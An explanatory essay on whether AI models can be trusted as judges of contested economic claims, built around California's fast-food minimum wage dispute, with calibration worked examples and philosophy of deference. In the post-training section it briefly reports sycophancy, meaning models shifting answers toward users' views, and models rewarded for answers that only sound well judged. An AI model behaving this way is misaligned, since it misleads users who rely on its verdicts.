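# Whether AI systems can be trusted as judges of contested economic and empirical claims

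## What does it mean for an AI system to judge a disputed claim?

A language model is an AI system trained first to continue text and then to answer users. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People ask them whether minimum wages reduce employment, whether tariffs raise prices, or which side of a policy dispute the evidence supports. Many of these questions involve contested claims, which are claims about how the world is or will be on which informed experts disagree. A model acts as a judge when its answer includes a verdict on which side is right, rather than only a list of the research. The person who asked then has to decide how much to trust that verdict.

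### Four kinds of claim in one dispute

On 1 April 2024, California raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour. Economists disagree about whether this reduced employment. In *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage*, Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2025) estimate that after one year, fast-food employment was 3% lower than it would otherwise have been in one government data set and 1.5% lower in another. After two years, the estimated loss was about 3.5% in both. Michael Reich of the University of California, Berkeley, used payroll, job-posting and phone-location data and, according to Fortune (2026), found that weekly wages rose 11% and employment did not fall. In *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, Dube (2026) used the same two government data sets as Clemens and colleagues and got both positive and negative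 estimates.

Some statements about minimum wages are factual claims, which records can settle. For example, California's statewide minimum will reach $17.40 on 1 January 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Newsom boasts of California's upcoming minimum wage increase* (2026). A comparison of two trends is factual too. *Did California's Fast Food Minimum Wage Reduce Employment?* (Clemens, Edwards and Meer, 2025) reported in its first version that fast-food employment in California fell by 2.7% relative to the rest of the country between September 2023 and September 2024.

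The claim that the law produced the drop is causal. It compares what happened with what would have happened without the law, which nobody can observe, so analysts have to construct it. When Clemens and colleagues adjusted for trends that were under way before the law, their estimate of the drop rose from 2.7% to 3.2%. Dube's results vary more with the choice of comparison. He reports an own-wage elasticity, the percentage change in employment for each 1% by which the policy raised wages. A conventional method, which subtracts the change elsewhere from the change in California, gives −0.19. Reweighting the comparison states to match California's earlier path gives −0.04. Since he puts the wage gain at about 7%, these figures imply job losses of roughly 1.3% and 0.3%. Another common method is the synthetic control, a weighted blend of other places that stands in for California without the law.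 *We Just Created More Than 1,000 Synthetic Controls* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how many blends are possible.

National Law Review's *California's Minimum Wage Is Going Up Again on January 1* notes that a state Fast Food Council may adjust the $20 rate, so someone might ask an AI system to forecast whether a further rise would cost jobs. The answer would apply a finding about one rise to another, and the size of the rise matters a good deal. Jonathan Meer, one of the economists behind the job-loss estimates, told Our Weekly (2025) that relatively small increases are unlikely to have major short-run effects on employment, but that California's increase was "well outside the bounds of anything we've seen previously". A verdict on "the minimum wage" that doesn't specify a rise is therefore close to useless.

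A disputed claim can also involve a value judgement about which outcomes are worth having and what to give up for them. Answering "Should the minimum wage rise?" requires all of these. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses bills for the US Congress, estimated that a $15 federal minimum would cut employment by 1.4 million jobs and take 900,000 people out of poverty, as Fortune (2021) reported. Two people can accept both estimates and still vote differently. Other outcomes matter too. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the economists who found job losses listed hours, prices, closures and income inequality among the things the law may also have changed.

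Political speech mixes different kinds of claim. Steve Hilton, a Republican candidate for governor, combined a value judgement with a forecast when he called the 2027 rise an "attack on workers" that will "crush small businesses". A model that answers the "should" question with only a yes or no does much the same, because its answer depends on how lost jobs are weighed against reduced poverty, and the reader cannot see that weighting.

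### How a model arrives at a verdict

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a word, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the piece that actually followed more probable. After a vast number of passages, the model can produce text much like what it trained on, including discussion of why economists distrust one comparison and prefer another. This ability is useful for judging claims, but the procedure never tests whether a passage is true, and how often a claim appears is a poor guide to how strong it is. For example, the first version of the California paper put the loss at 18,000 jobs, and the economics blog Marginal Revolution repeated the figure in *The CA Minimum Wage Increase* (2026). Each repetition adds to the text from which later models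 learn without adding evidence for the figure.

Training text also ends at a date called the training cutoff. A model with a cutoff at the end of 2025 could have learned the first job-loss estimates but not Reich's or Dube's paper, so it might describe the literature as one-sided even though it has since split. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) compared 15 models with the votes of a panel of academic economists. They suspect that much of the models' apparent expertise depends on how much the training text covers a topic.

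In the next stage, post-training, people write or rate answers and the developer adjusts the model to make the better-rated kind more likely. This turns a system that continues text into one that answers questions, and it can also improve judgement. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) showed models a deliberately falsified result from one economic study, then asked them to predict the result of a related study. Instruction-trained versions of the open model Qwen3 were on average 20 percentage points more accurate than versions without that training.

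The weak point is that raters can seldom tell whether an answer is right about, for example, fast-food employment in California, though they can see at once whether it is clear, courteous and balanced. They may therefore reward answers that merely sound well judged, or answers they agree with. Rewarding agreement is one suspected source of sycophancy, which means shifting an answer towards the user's view without a reason that bears on its truth. Raters may also reward vagueness. Gürdal and Torul found that models almost never choose "Strongly Agree" and attribute this to post-training, but that is an inference, because they did not test the same models before and after post-training.

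Some products add web search, in which software runs a query and puts text from the pages it finds into the model's input before the model answers. This can fix the cutoff problem by supplying the $17.40 rate or the revised version of a paper. It also makes the verdict depend on which pages the search returns. For example, the Cato brief and the Fortune report on Reich would give the model opposite findings to start from.

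Even a sound study can mislead if it does not fit the case. Lee and colleagues tested 19 models on predicting a study's effect sign (positive, negative, mixed or statistically insignificant). Accuracy rose from 83% to 88% when they added a related study with the same effect sign, but fell from 56% to 44% when the added study had a different one. The researchers supplied the findings directly rather than through a web search, so the comparison is inexact, but search results also become part of the model's input, and a search engine has no better way to determine which study applies.

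### Degrees of reliance

Someone can use a model only to find sources, then read the papers and draw their own conclusion. Looking up the papers quickly exposes invented references, but not omissions. A list that included Clemens and colleagues but left out Dube and Reich could be accurate in every entry and still misrepresent the evidence.

The model's verdict has to meet a higher standard when a reader uses it as one input alongside, say, a news report and an economist's comment. The reader then needs at least a rough idea of how often the model is right on questions of this type. The reader also risks double counting. If the model found the same news report through a search, its verdict adds little to what the reader already had.

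Deference means accepting a judge's verdict because the judge gave it, without being able to check the grounds. A voter defers if they cannot assess Dube's reweighting, ask a model whether the $20 wage reduced employment, and accept the answer. No later step will catch a mistake, so the voter depends entirely on the model's reliability, which needs to have been measured first.

### Four substitutes for an answer key

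An examiner can grade a model on arithmetic by checking its answers against a key. A contested claim has no such key because the people qualified to write one disagree, so researchers use substitutes.

One way to score a model's judgments is to compare them with expert opinion. Researchers ask a panel of experts, take the modal vote (the answer that more experts chose than any other), and mark the model right when it matches. Gürdal and Torul, who use this method, point out that where only 40% of the panel picked the modal answer, the score does not separate agreeing with the dominant view from being correct. If the modal answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

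Using published findings as the answer key avoids the need for a vote. Lee and colleagues took 10,490 results from 2,595 economics and finance papers and marked a model right when it predicted the sign of the effect under each paper's preferred analysis. They describe this as predicting what studies report, not as establishing cause, which seems right. A high score shows that a model can anticipate what leading journals print, but not whether a finding is true, how large the effect is, or whether it holds elsewhere. Papers also change. The California estimate for the first year was 3.2% in July 2025, and in the revision it is 3% or 1.5%, depending on the data set. For this policy, the literature would also supply two answer keys, one from Clemens and colleagues and another from Reich.

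Later events are the cleanest test of some forecasts, but policy forecasts are often conditional. CBO's *The Effects on Employment and Family Income* gave a median estimate of 1.3 million jobs lost in 2025 under a $15 federal minimum wage, with about a two-thirds chance that the loss would fall between roughly zero and 3.7 million. The federal minimum has stayed at $7.25 since 2009, so the forecast can't be checked against what happened. Even if Congress had passed the increase, employment figures for 2025 would not have shown how much of any change was due to it. Someone would have had to estimate that, which raises the causal problem again.

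The remaining option is for people or the model to analyze the data afresh, which at least deals with the evidence rather than opinions about it. But Dube's 32 versions of the analysis, on data that Clemens and colleagues also used, gave elasticities from −0.29 to +0.26. For a 7% wage gain, that range runs from a 2% loss of jobs to a gain of nearly 2%. *We've Got You Covered* (Melo, Neumark and colleagues, 2026) has since added evidence from individual establishments. Better data may narrow the range, but each new analysis is one more estimate that depends on the choices made in producing it.

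A model that did well by all four measures would deserve more trust than one that did well by only one, but not four times as much, because the measures are not independent. Panel members read the published papers, which are analyses of data, so an error in the literature can pass into several answer keys at once.

### Scoring a model's confidence

A verdict is more useful if it comes with an accurate estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. An AI system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. For example, of a hundred answers it gives with 80% confidence, about eighty should be correct.

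The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by stated confidence. For each bin it takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy, ignoring whether the gap is up or down, multiplies it by the bin's share of all answers, and adds up the results:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The Brier score works answer by answer. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, subtracts that from the stated confidence, squares the difference and averages over all N answers:

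Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

Lower is better for both. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model predicts the effect signs of ten policies and gets six right.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Contribution to ECE | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 | 3 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.84 |
| 70% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08 | 2 × 0.09 + 2 × 0.49 = 1.16 |
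| 50% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.2 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 0.25 = 0.50 |
| All | 10 | 6 | 60% | ECE = 0.14 | 2.50 ÷ 10 = 0.25 |

A model that said 50% every time would get a Brier score of 0.25 whatever it answered, so by this measure these confidence figures are no better than a constant 50%.

Two models can have the same ECE but different Brier scores. A model that states 60% confidence on all ten questions and gets six right has a perfect ECE of 0, but its confidence can't be used to tell which six are right. Its Brier score is 0.24. Another model might also get six right, but state 80% confidence on five questions and get four of them, then state 40% on the other five and get two. Its ECE is also 0, but its Brier score is better, at 0.20, because its confidence separates the more reliable answers from the less reliable ones, which is information someone needs when deciding whether to rely on a given answer.

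Under both formulas, an answer is right if it matches the key the researcher chose. Suppose one of the correct answers at 90% in the table was that California's $20 minimum wage reduced employment, and the key was the finding by Clemens and colleagues. If the researcher used Reich's finding instead, that answer would be wrong. The ECE would rise from 0.14 to 0.24 and the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.33, although the model's output would be identical.

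## When is it reasonable to defer to a judge one cannot check?

A voter who wants to know whether California's $20 minimum wage cost jobs could look up two economists, find that they disagree, and have no way of telling who is right. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, calls this the novice/2-expert problem. Goldman's novice has no opinions on the subject firm enough to set against an expert's, and no time or ability to become an expert before having to decide. Another labour economist could check both economists' claims against what she knows about labour markets, but the voter can only judge which of the two is more believable. Someone who asks a language model to settle the matter has the same problem with the model.

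### What a novice can find out about an adviser

Goldman lists five sources of evidence: the arguments each expert offers, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who assess experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Arguments are of limited help to outsiders because they consist largely of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth an outsider cannot determine. A voter can understand the sentence "the reweighted states match California's earlier path better" and still be unable to assess it. Goldman thinks a debate can still be informative, because an economist who answers every objection probably knows more than one who leaves several unanswered. But he warns that quick, smooth answers are poor signs of knowledge, since well-coached witnesses give them too. The warning applies even more to language models, which produce fluent prose whether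 or not the verdict is right. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that when a system displays step-by-step reasoning, users come to see it as superior to themselves and defer to it. Users can read a model's whole argument and question it for longer than most economists would allow, but they still can't check the esoteric statements.

On agreement, Goldman uses probability theory. Suppose that expert X believes a hypothesis H. How far this should move a novice depends on a likelihood ratio:

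P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)

If a second expert, Y, also believes H, the novice multiplies that by another ratio:

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)

Suppose X accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones. X is then twice as likely to accept a claim if it is true, and this ratio of 2 raises a novice's probability that an accepted claim is true from 50% to 67%. If Y is equally accurate, judges independently and also accepts the claim, the two ratios multiply to 4 and the probability rises to 80%. But if Y repeats X's view nine times out of ten, whether X is right or wrong, Y's ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1. The probability then stays at 67%, even if a hundred more people like Y agree.

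A model that learned from a job-loss estimate and from news stories repeating it may accept the estimate whether or not it is true. If so, the model's agreement is no reason to believe the economists behind the estimate more. The same problem can arise when models agree with each other. In *When experts disagree*, David Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but disputes Goldman's proof, which he says relies on an illegitimate assumption. He denies that agreement without independence is always worthless. Even if he is right, users have little basis for deciding how much weight to give a model's agreement, because they cannot see which texts shaped its answer.

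Appraisals include credentials such as degrees. Goldman treats a degree as a kind of agreement, because established experts award it when they are satisfied that the candidate has mastered the field's methods and basic facts. The nearest equivalent for a model is a test score, such as its rate of agreement with Gürdal and Torul's panel of economists. Anyone can look up a published score, but it applies only to the questions in the test and the version of the model tested. Human credentials don't guarantee much either. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found little scientific support for the expertise of mental health professionals despite their many qualifications.

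Interests are often easier to discover. A voter can often find out who funds an economist, and conclusions can vary with the funder. Goldman describes a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies that build chatbots have interests too. They want customers to come back and have views on regulation, and a user can learn a company's name without learning which answers it rewarded in post-training. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) is therefore too generous to chatbots when it suggests that AI systems may have an advantage in this respect because they operate without social or economic pressures. A model can also pick up biases from its sources. If the published studies of a drug lean towards the sponsor, a faithful summary of them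 will too. Goldman considers a bias that runs through a whole field especially hard for novices to detect, since the other experts they might consult share it.

That leaves track records, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can check some of an expert's answers because a statement can be esoteric at one time and plain to everybody later. Goldman's example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will know. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right must have some special knowledge or method, even if the novice has no idea what it is.

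Models' track records are easier to establish than economists', because researchers can put thousands of questions to a model and publish the results, whereas most economists never write down enough predictions for anyone to score. Still, the record may belong to a version that the developer has since replaced. More seriously, the causal claim about the $20 wage never becomes plain in the way the eclipse does. A good record on questions that events have settled therefore supports a verdict on the wage claim only if the same abilities produce both. Goldman admits that novices can seldom get the track records they need even for human experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about his approach, although it agrees that novices have little hope of settling the issue for themselves.

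### How much of one's own view to give up

Deference can still be rational. The philosopher John Hardwig argues in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that people often have better grounds for trusting an expert than for relying on their own reasoning. His best-known example is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have produced all of its evidence alone. If each had accepted only what they could check personally, none would have known the result. Hardwig concludes that a layperson can gain knowledge from an expert, but that this trust is at least partly blind.

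Goldman thinks trust in an expert need not be completely blind. A voter may lack an economist's reasons for a claim but still have reason to think they are good. The same standard seems fair for a model. Its user doesn't have to follow the statistics, but does need some evidence that the model handles such questions well.

Linda Zagzebski holds in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that when someone recognises an authority, the authority's belief should replace their own reasons on the matter rather than be weighed alongside them. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) explains that she adapted this "pre-emption thesis" from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. The main argument for it is about track records. Suppose a voter would get 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, an adviser would get 80% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 44% of the questions, and the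 adviser will be right in 73% of those disagreements. With nothing else to go on, the voter does best by always adopting the adviser's answer.

On the same numbers, the voter and the adviser are right 86% of the time when they agree, and the adviser is right 73% of the time when they disagree. A voter who discards their own view gets just as many answers right but can no longer tell which answers are more reliable. The calculation assumes that the adviser answered independently, which may not be true if the adviser is a model and the voter told it their view before asking.

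Other philosophers object to pre-emption itself, because an authority may not have considered everything the novice knows. For example, a restaurant manager who cut her employees' hours after the law took effect, but dismissed nobody, knows something that a count of jobs would not show. Lange worries that because an AI system is so often right, users will assume it has already taken such things into account.

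Jennifer Lackey's objection concerns people who have learned to trust the wrong authority. If a member of a closed community sets aside their own reasons whenever the leader speaks, they discard the doubts that might have exposed the leader. Lange believes AI makes this worse because the systems show no hesitation or self-doubt and few visible signs of failure. That description fits a program that returns only a diagnosis better than it fits a chatbot, which can express doubt and may contradict itself, though a user has to ask the same question twice to notice the contradiction.

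Christoph Jäger, Katherine Dormandy and Arnon Keren have made the related argument that replacing one's own reasons cuts a belief off from its basis. A doctor who adopts a system's diagnosis without knowing which features of the scan mattered has given up her own medical reasoning without getting any to replace it. Language models do give reasons, but these may not be the reasons that produced the verdict.

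Lackey and several of the other critics prefer a "total evidence" view, on which an expert's opinion counts heavily but joins the novice's other evidence. Lange adapts this view to AI. On his version, a user defers by default to a system that has shown itself superior in a field, but withholds or reconsiders deference in any of these circumstances:

- the question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the system;
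- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- the user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

Contested claims meet the third condition almost by definition, because a model that sides with either Clemens or Reich contradicts an expert. Under Lange's rule, the voter should then withhold deference unless somebody has shown that the model is clearly more reliable than the economist it contradicts. The first condition is also hard to satisfy, because validation requires known answers. Lange concludes that few current systems qualify for deference. His closest examples are narrow systems, such as medical imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical testing and let clinicians second-guess odd results.

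### Whether an AI system can be an authority at all

Lange's rule presupposes that a machine could be an epistemic authority, meaning a source whose superior position gives others reason to believe what it tells them. He builds on Rico Hauswald, who proposed the category of "artificial epistemic authorities", and on Jäger's definition of an authority. Jäger requires that an authority be in a substantially better position than the other person in some field, and that the person correctly believe it is able and prepared to help them reach their goals there. Lange argues that some AI systems meet this standard because they make fewer errors than human experts. Some philosophers also require an authority to hold beliefs and to be able to explain its reasons. Lange argues that definitions requiring belief must be wrong because AI systems intuitively serve as authorities already, but this won't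 persuade anyone who doesn't share the intuition.

The strongest case against deferring to an AI judge concerns responsibility. According to Sparrow and colleagues (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, nobody can hold a machine to account for the value of its outputs, so these justify belief or action only where at least one person accepts responsibility for them. In the California dispute, for example, Clemens and colleagues put their names to a figure, and when they revised it, readers could see who had changed what. No one is accountable in that way for a chatbot's verdict on the same question. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, likewise argues against Hauswald that a language model cannot be an authority if it cannot take responsibility. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) objects instead that AI systems, however accurate their predictions, lack the understanding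 that expertise requires.

In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply to another critic, Boisseau, that the comparison between AI and experts was meant to show that AI is a potential source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They suggest that a system might be both a scientific instrument and an expert, two categories that people usually keep apart.

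The responsibility objection seems right about testimony, but it does not settle whether to rely on a model. People rely on thermometers, which cannot be held responsible for their readings, because manufacturers check them against known temperatures. Contested claims have no known answers to check a model against. However the argument about authority is resolved, the voter still needs evidence that the model is reliable. Accountability also matters in practice, because an economist who is publicly wrong risks their reputation and so has a motive to correct the mistake.

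### The adviser someone would otherwise ask

A model could fall well short of ideal and still be better than the alternative. The best-known evidence on human experts comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over roughly two decades, he collected more than 82,000 probability forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. The specialists were barely more accurate than well-informed people forecasting outside their own field, and simple statistical rules that projected past trends did better than either. Forecasters who drew on many ideas and revised their views did better than those who explained everything with one big theory. The experts the media consulted most tended to be more overconfident than the rest.

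These forecasts show that credentials and prominence are weak evidence of accuracy, even among people whose job is to give opinions, so the experts the public hears from most are not necessarily the most accurate. But the forecasts were about events such as elections, wars and changes in economic growth, so they do not show that labour economists are bad at assessing studies of the minimum wage.

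Few voters can consult Dube directly. They usually rely on a newspaper columnist, a relative or a candidate for office, and a model that describes both sets of findings may well serve them better than a candidate's slogan. But voters know that a candidate wants votes and can discount the claim, while a model's leanings are harder to see. Tetlock's results lower the standard a model has to meet, but someone still has to test whether the model meets it.

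### The argument from breadth

People often skip that test because models seem to know so much. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, describe the hopes that scientists have for AI and warn that these tools can leave users believing they understand more than they do. One of the hopes, as HealthExec's *3 'illusions,' 3 'visions' that AI-using researchers need to know to avoid* summarises them, is of an "oracle" that surveys the literature more exhaustively than people can. Another is of an "arbiter" that settles disagreements more objectively than people do. It is easy to slide from the first to the second. In everyday terms, the model has read everything, so its verdict deserves deference. Written out, the argument is:

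1. The model has learned from far more of the research on this question than any adviser the user could consult.
2. It is reasonable to defer to the most reliable adviser available.
3. Therefore, it is reasonable to defer to the model's verdict.

The first premise is plausible for many questions, although the training text may omit recent or paywalled papers. The second is roughly what Hardwig and Zagzebski defend, and a critic could accept a weaker version for the sake of argument. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the first premise is about how much research the model has learned from and the second is about reliability. The argument also needs the premise that an adviser who has learned from more of the research is more reliable at weighing it.

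Goldman's account of expertise gives a reason to doubt this premise. He separates a field's primary questions, such as whether minimum wages reduce employment, from its secondary questions, which concern the existing evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. Thorough knowledge of the secondary questions makes someone an expert only in a weak sense. Strong expertise also requires an unusually large store of true beliefs on the primary questions and the skill to apply that knowledge to new ones. Two people could know the same literature equally well and reach opposite conclusions, so at least one of them would be wrong. Thomas Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, treats weak expertise as ordinary expertise in a very specific subject, the literature. On that reading, it might be reasonable to defer to a model about what economists have published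 on the minimum wage but not about what the minimum wage does.

The California dispute also suggests that wide reading does not guarantee sound weighing. Clemens and Dube are both specialists, yet they disagree even about the same data, and the reason is unlikely to be that one of them hasn't read enough. A defender of the argument could claim only that wide reading makes sound weighing more likely, other things being equal. This may be true of economists, who learn to criticise studies while they read them and have colleagues who point out their mistakes. Whether it is also true of language models is an empirical question that cannot be settled by the size of their training text.

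## How does summarising research differ from judging it?

Whether wide reading makes a language model good at weighing evidence depends on whether weighing means evidence synthesis or expert judgement. Synthesis is collecting and summarising what many studies report on a question, while judgement is deciding what those studies support, including which ones to discount and whether they apply to the case at hand. A summary of the minimum-wage literature can describe every study correctly without making any of those decisions, and a reader who doesn't know the literature won't notice that they are missing.

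### What a good economist does

An economist who wants to know whether minimum wages reduce employment starts by finding the studies, including working papers that no journal has accepted and revisions that replace earlier estimates. A summary that omits one of them reads as smoothly as a complete one.

She then asks whether each study shows cause and effect. In the California dispute, that depends largely on which places the study uses for comparison. Summaries tend to state the effect without describing the comparison, so a reader who sees "The study found that the law reduced employment" can't tell whether the comparison was careful or careless.

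Selective publication is harder to deal with. If journals prefer striking results, the published studies can be skewed in one direction even though every team worked honestly, and a summary of them won't show what went unpublished.

The economist also gives more weight to precise studies, whereas "most studies find job losses" counts a survey of forty restaurants and a payroll file for a whole state equally. She then asks whether the results apply to the case in question, which is a known difficulty for models. A summary can leave out the place, the years or the size of the wage rise, which makes the finding look like a general law.

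Finally, she states what would change her conclusion, such as a large study with a better comparison group that found no loss. If she left this out, it would perhaps be the hardest omission to notice, because a verdict seems complete without it. But readers need it to tell when new evidence has overturned the verdict.

### An invented literature

Suppose each 1% rise in the minimum wage lowers teenage employment by 0.05%, so the true effect is −0.05. Of ten published studies that estimate this effect, eight are small, with a standard error of 0.10, and two are large, with a standard error of 0.02. (The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies by chance.) The two large studies' estimates average −0.05.

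Journals published the small studies only because their results were statistically significant, which usually means that the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To be published, a small study therefore had to find an effect of at least about 0.20 in size, four times the true one. The eight published ones average −0.24. Only about 7% of such studies would find an effect beyond −0.20 by chance, so eight published studies suggest that around 110 teams ran one and about 100 didn't publish their results.

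A simple average counts every published study equally:

(8 × −0.24 + 2 × −0.05) ÷ 10 = −0.20

Precision weighting multiplies each estimate by one over its squared standard error, which is 100 for a small study and 2,500 for a large one:

(8 × 100 × −0.24 + 2 × 2,500 × −0.05) ÷ (8 × 100 + 2 × 2,500) = −0.08

This estimate is much closer to the truth but still about 50% too strong. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to −0.05, with the true value at the very edge. Weighting reduces the influence of the noisy studies but doesn't correct for the missing ones.

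Economists can correct for these biases by fitting a line through the estimates plotted against their standard errors and reading off its value at a standard error of zero. A variant uses squared standard errors. They can also exclude the small studies.

| Method | Estimate | Teenage jobs lost after a 10% rise |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | −0.20 | 2.0% |
| Precision weighting | −0.08 | 0.8% |
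| Line through standard errors | 0.00 | none |
| Line through squared standard errors | −0.04 | 0.4% |
| Large studies only | −0.05 | 0.5% |

Dropping the small studies gives the right answer here, but an economist who didn't already know the truth would have to defend that choice, because the small studies may have covered places where the effect really was stronger. Weighting by precision can also mislead, since a standard error measures only the uncertainty due to chance. If both large studies used a poor comparison group, the weighting formula would still give them 86% of the weight. A third large study that found −0.20 would double the average of the large ones, to −0.10.

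"Ten studies point to job losses, most of them substantial" would be a fair summary of this literature, but it would leave the reader with an effect about four times too large. A model trained on published text has a similar problem, because its training included the eight small studies but not the hundred unpublished ones. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes testing whether models make larger errors in medical fields where the share of positive results among published studies most exceeds the success rate in trial registries.

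### Summaries that claim more than the study

Models often leave out the limits of a finding when they summarise it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries turned claims about the people studied into claims about a whole category, past tense into present, or descriptions into recommendations. For example, one trial found that a weekly dose of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

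Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 included one in 46 to 93 of their summaries of the same abstracts, depending on the model and the prompt. Claude models did so in 19 to 40, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. Telling models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, although it helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet avoid them.

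Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of medical articles with summaries of the same articles that specialists wrote for NEJM Journal Watch. The specialists' summaries were no broader, statistically, than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in those by the specialists.

The most common change was from a specific group to a whole category, which would turn a finding about California's fast-food chains into one about minimum wages in general. A change of tense seems less serious. The researchers did not assess whether the broader claims were true. All ten models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The difference between Claude and LLaMA suggests that overgeneralising depends on how developers train particular models and is avoidable.

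### What makes a source count

When two sources disagree, an economist asks how each reached its conclusion. Early tests suggested that models relied on more superficial features of the text. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 a disputed question with one web passage arguing yes and another arguing no, and recorded which passage the answer agreed with. Models were substantially more likely to side with a passage when it had an added opening line saying it was about the question, while adding scientific references tended to make no difference or make them less likely to side with it. The passages came without web addresses or dates, so the models had little information about the publisher, but they could still see whether a passage cited research.

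Later models do respond to who is making a claim. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They gave the models conflicting facts about fictional people, buildings and organisations, with an invented source for each version. Nearly all the models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. But when the researchers printed a social media user's version twice, all 13 preferred it to the government's, even though both copies came from the same user. When the researchers instead named two users as the sources of a single copy, the models still preferred the government's version.

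An economist would do nearly the reverse, ignoring the duplicate and giving at least some credit to the second source. With web search, a model that favours repetition might give more weight to twenty news stories repeating one job-loss estimate than to a single better study. The models in this experiment had to answer without reasoning step by step, so reasoning may reduce the problem. Telling them to ignore repetition weakened the effect but usually did not remove it. Extra training of one small model, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect by up to 79%.

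A retraction, in which a journal withdraws a paper, is about the clearest reason to discount a study. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open-weight models without web access about 161 retracted papers that had attracted wide attention, all retracted at least nine months before the models' training cutoffs. The models described between 82% and 88% of the papers as not retracted. They hardly ever made the opposite mistake, falsely claiming a retraction in 28 of nearly 49,000 answers based on titles and abstracts.

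Thelwall then asked the same models whether published articles contained clear errors of method. Gemma 3 reported such errors in at least 97% of the articles from each of eight journals, and GPT OSS in 58% to 95%, depending on the journal. An informal check of 30 articles found plausible errors in only two, along with some trivial slips and false alarms. A model that flags nearly every paper is little more useful than one that flags none, because neither separates good studies from bad. Models with web search can identify retracted studies by finding the retraction notice, but no notice exists for a study that is merely weak. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) also reports that a language model's confidence did not properly reflect how unreliable its evidence was.

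### Automated reviews

A systematic review searches for and combines all the relevant studies by a set method. According to Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, one takes 67 weeks on average, so even partial automation would be valuable. Models already do some parts of the job well:

- Achterberg, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *OpenExtract*, compared a system that copies data out of papers with human researchers working on the same review of digital health. Its precision (the share of its entries that were right) and recall (the share of the right entries that it found) both exceeded 0.8.
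- *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports parity with specialists on research into whether microbes cause cancer. Its questions cover sampling, sample size, statistical methods and overall strength of evidence, so they go beyond copying out results.
- Vowels and Cummins (2026), in *Kurate*, used models to grade 4,347 papers, most of them reports of randomised trials, on eight aspects of quality such as causal identification and selective reporting. The most frequent problems concerned statistical power, selective reporting and the lack of an analysis plan fixed in advance.

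A summary skips these steps, and few human teams could grade thousands of papers for a single question. But small errors early on can badly distort the result. At a precision just above 0.8, nearly one entry in five is wrong. If a system recorded the standard error of one small study in the invented literature as 0.01 instead of 0.10, the precision-weighted average would jump from −0.08 to −0.18.

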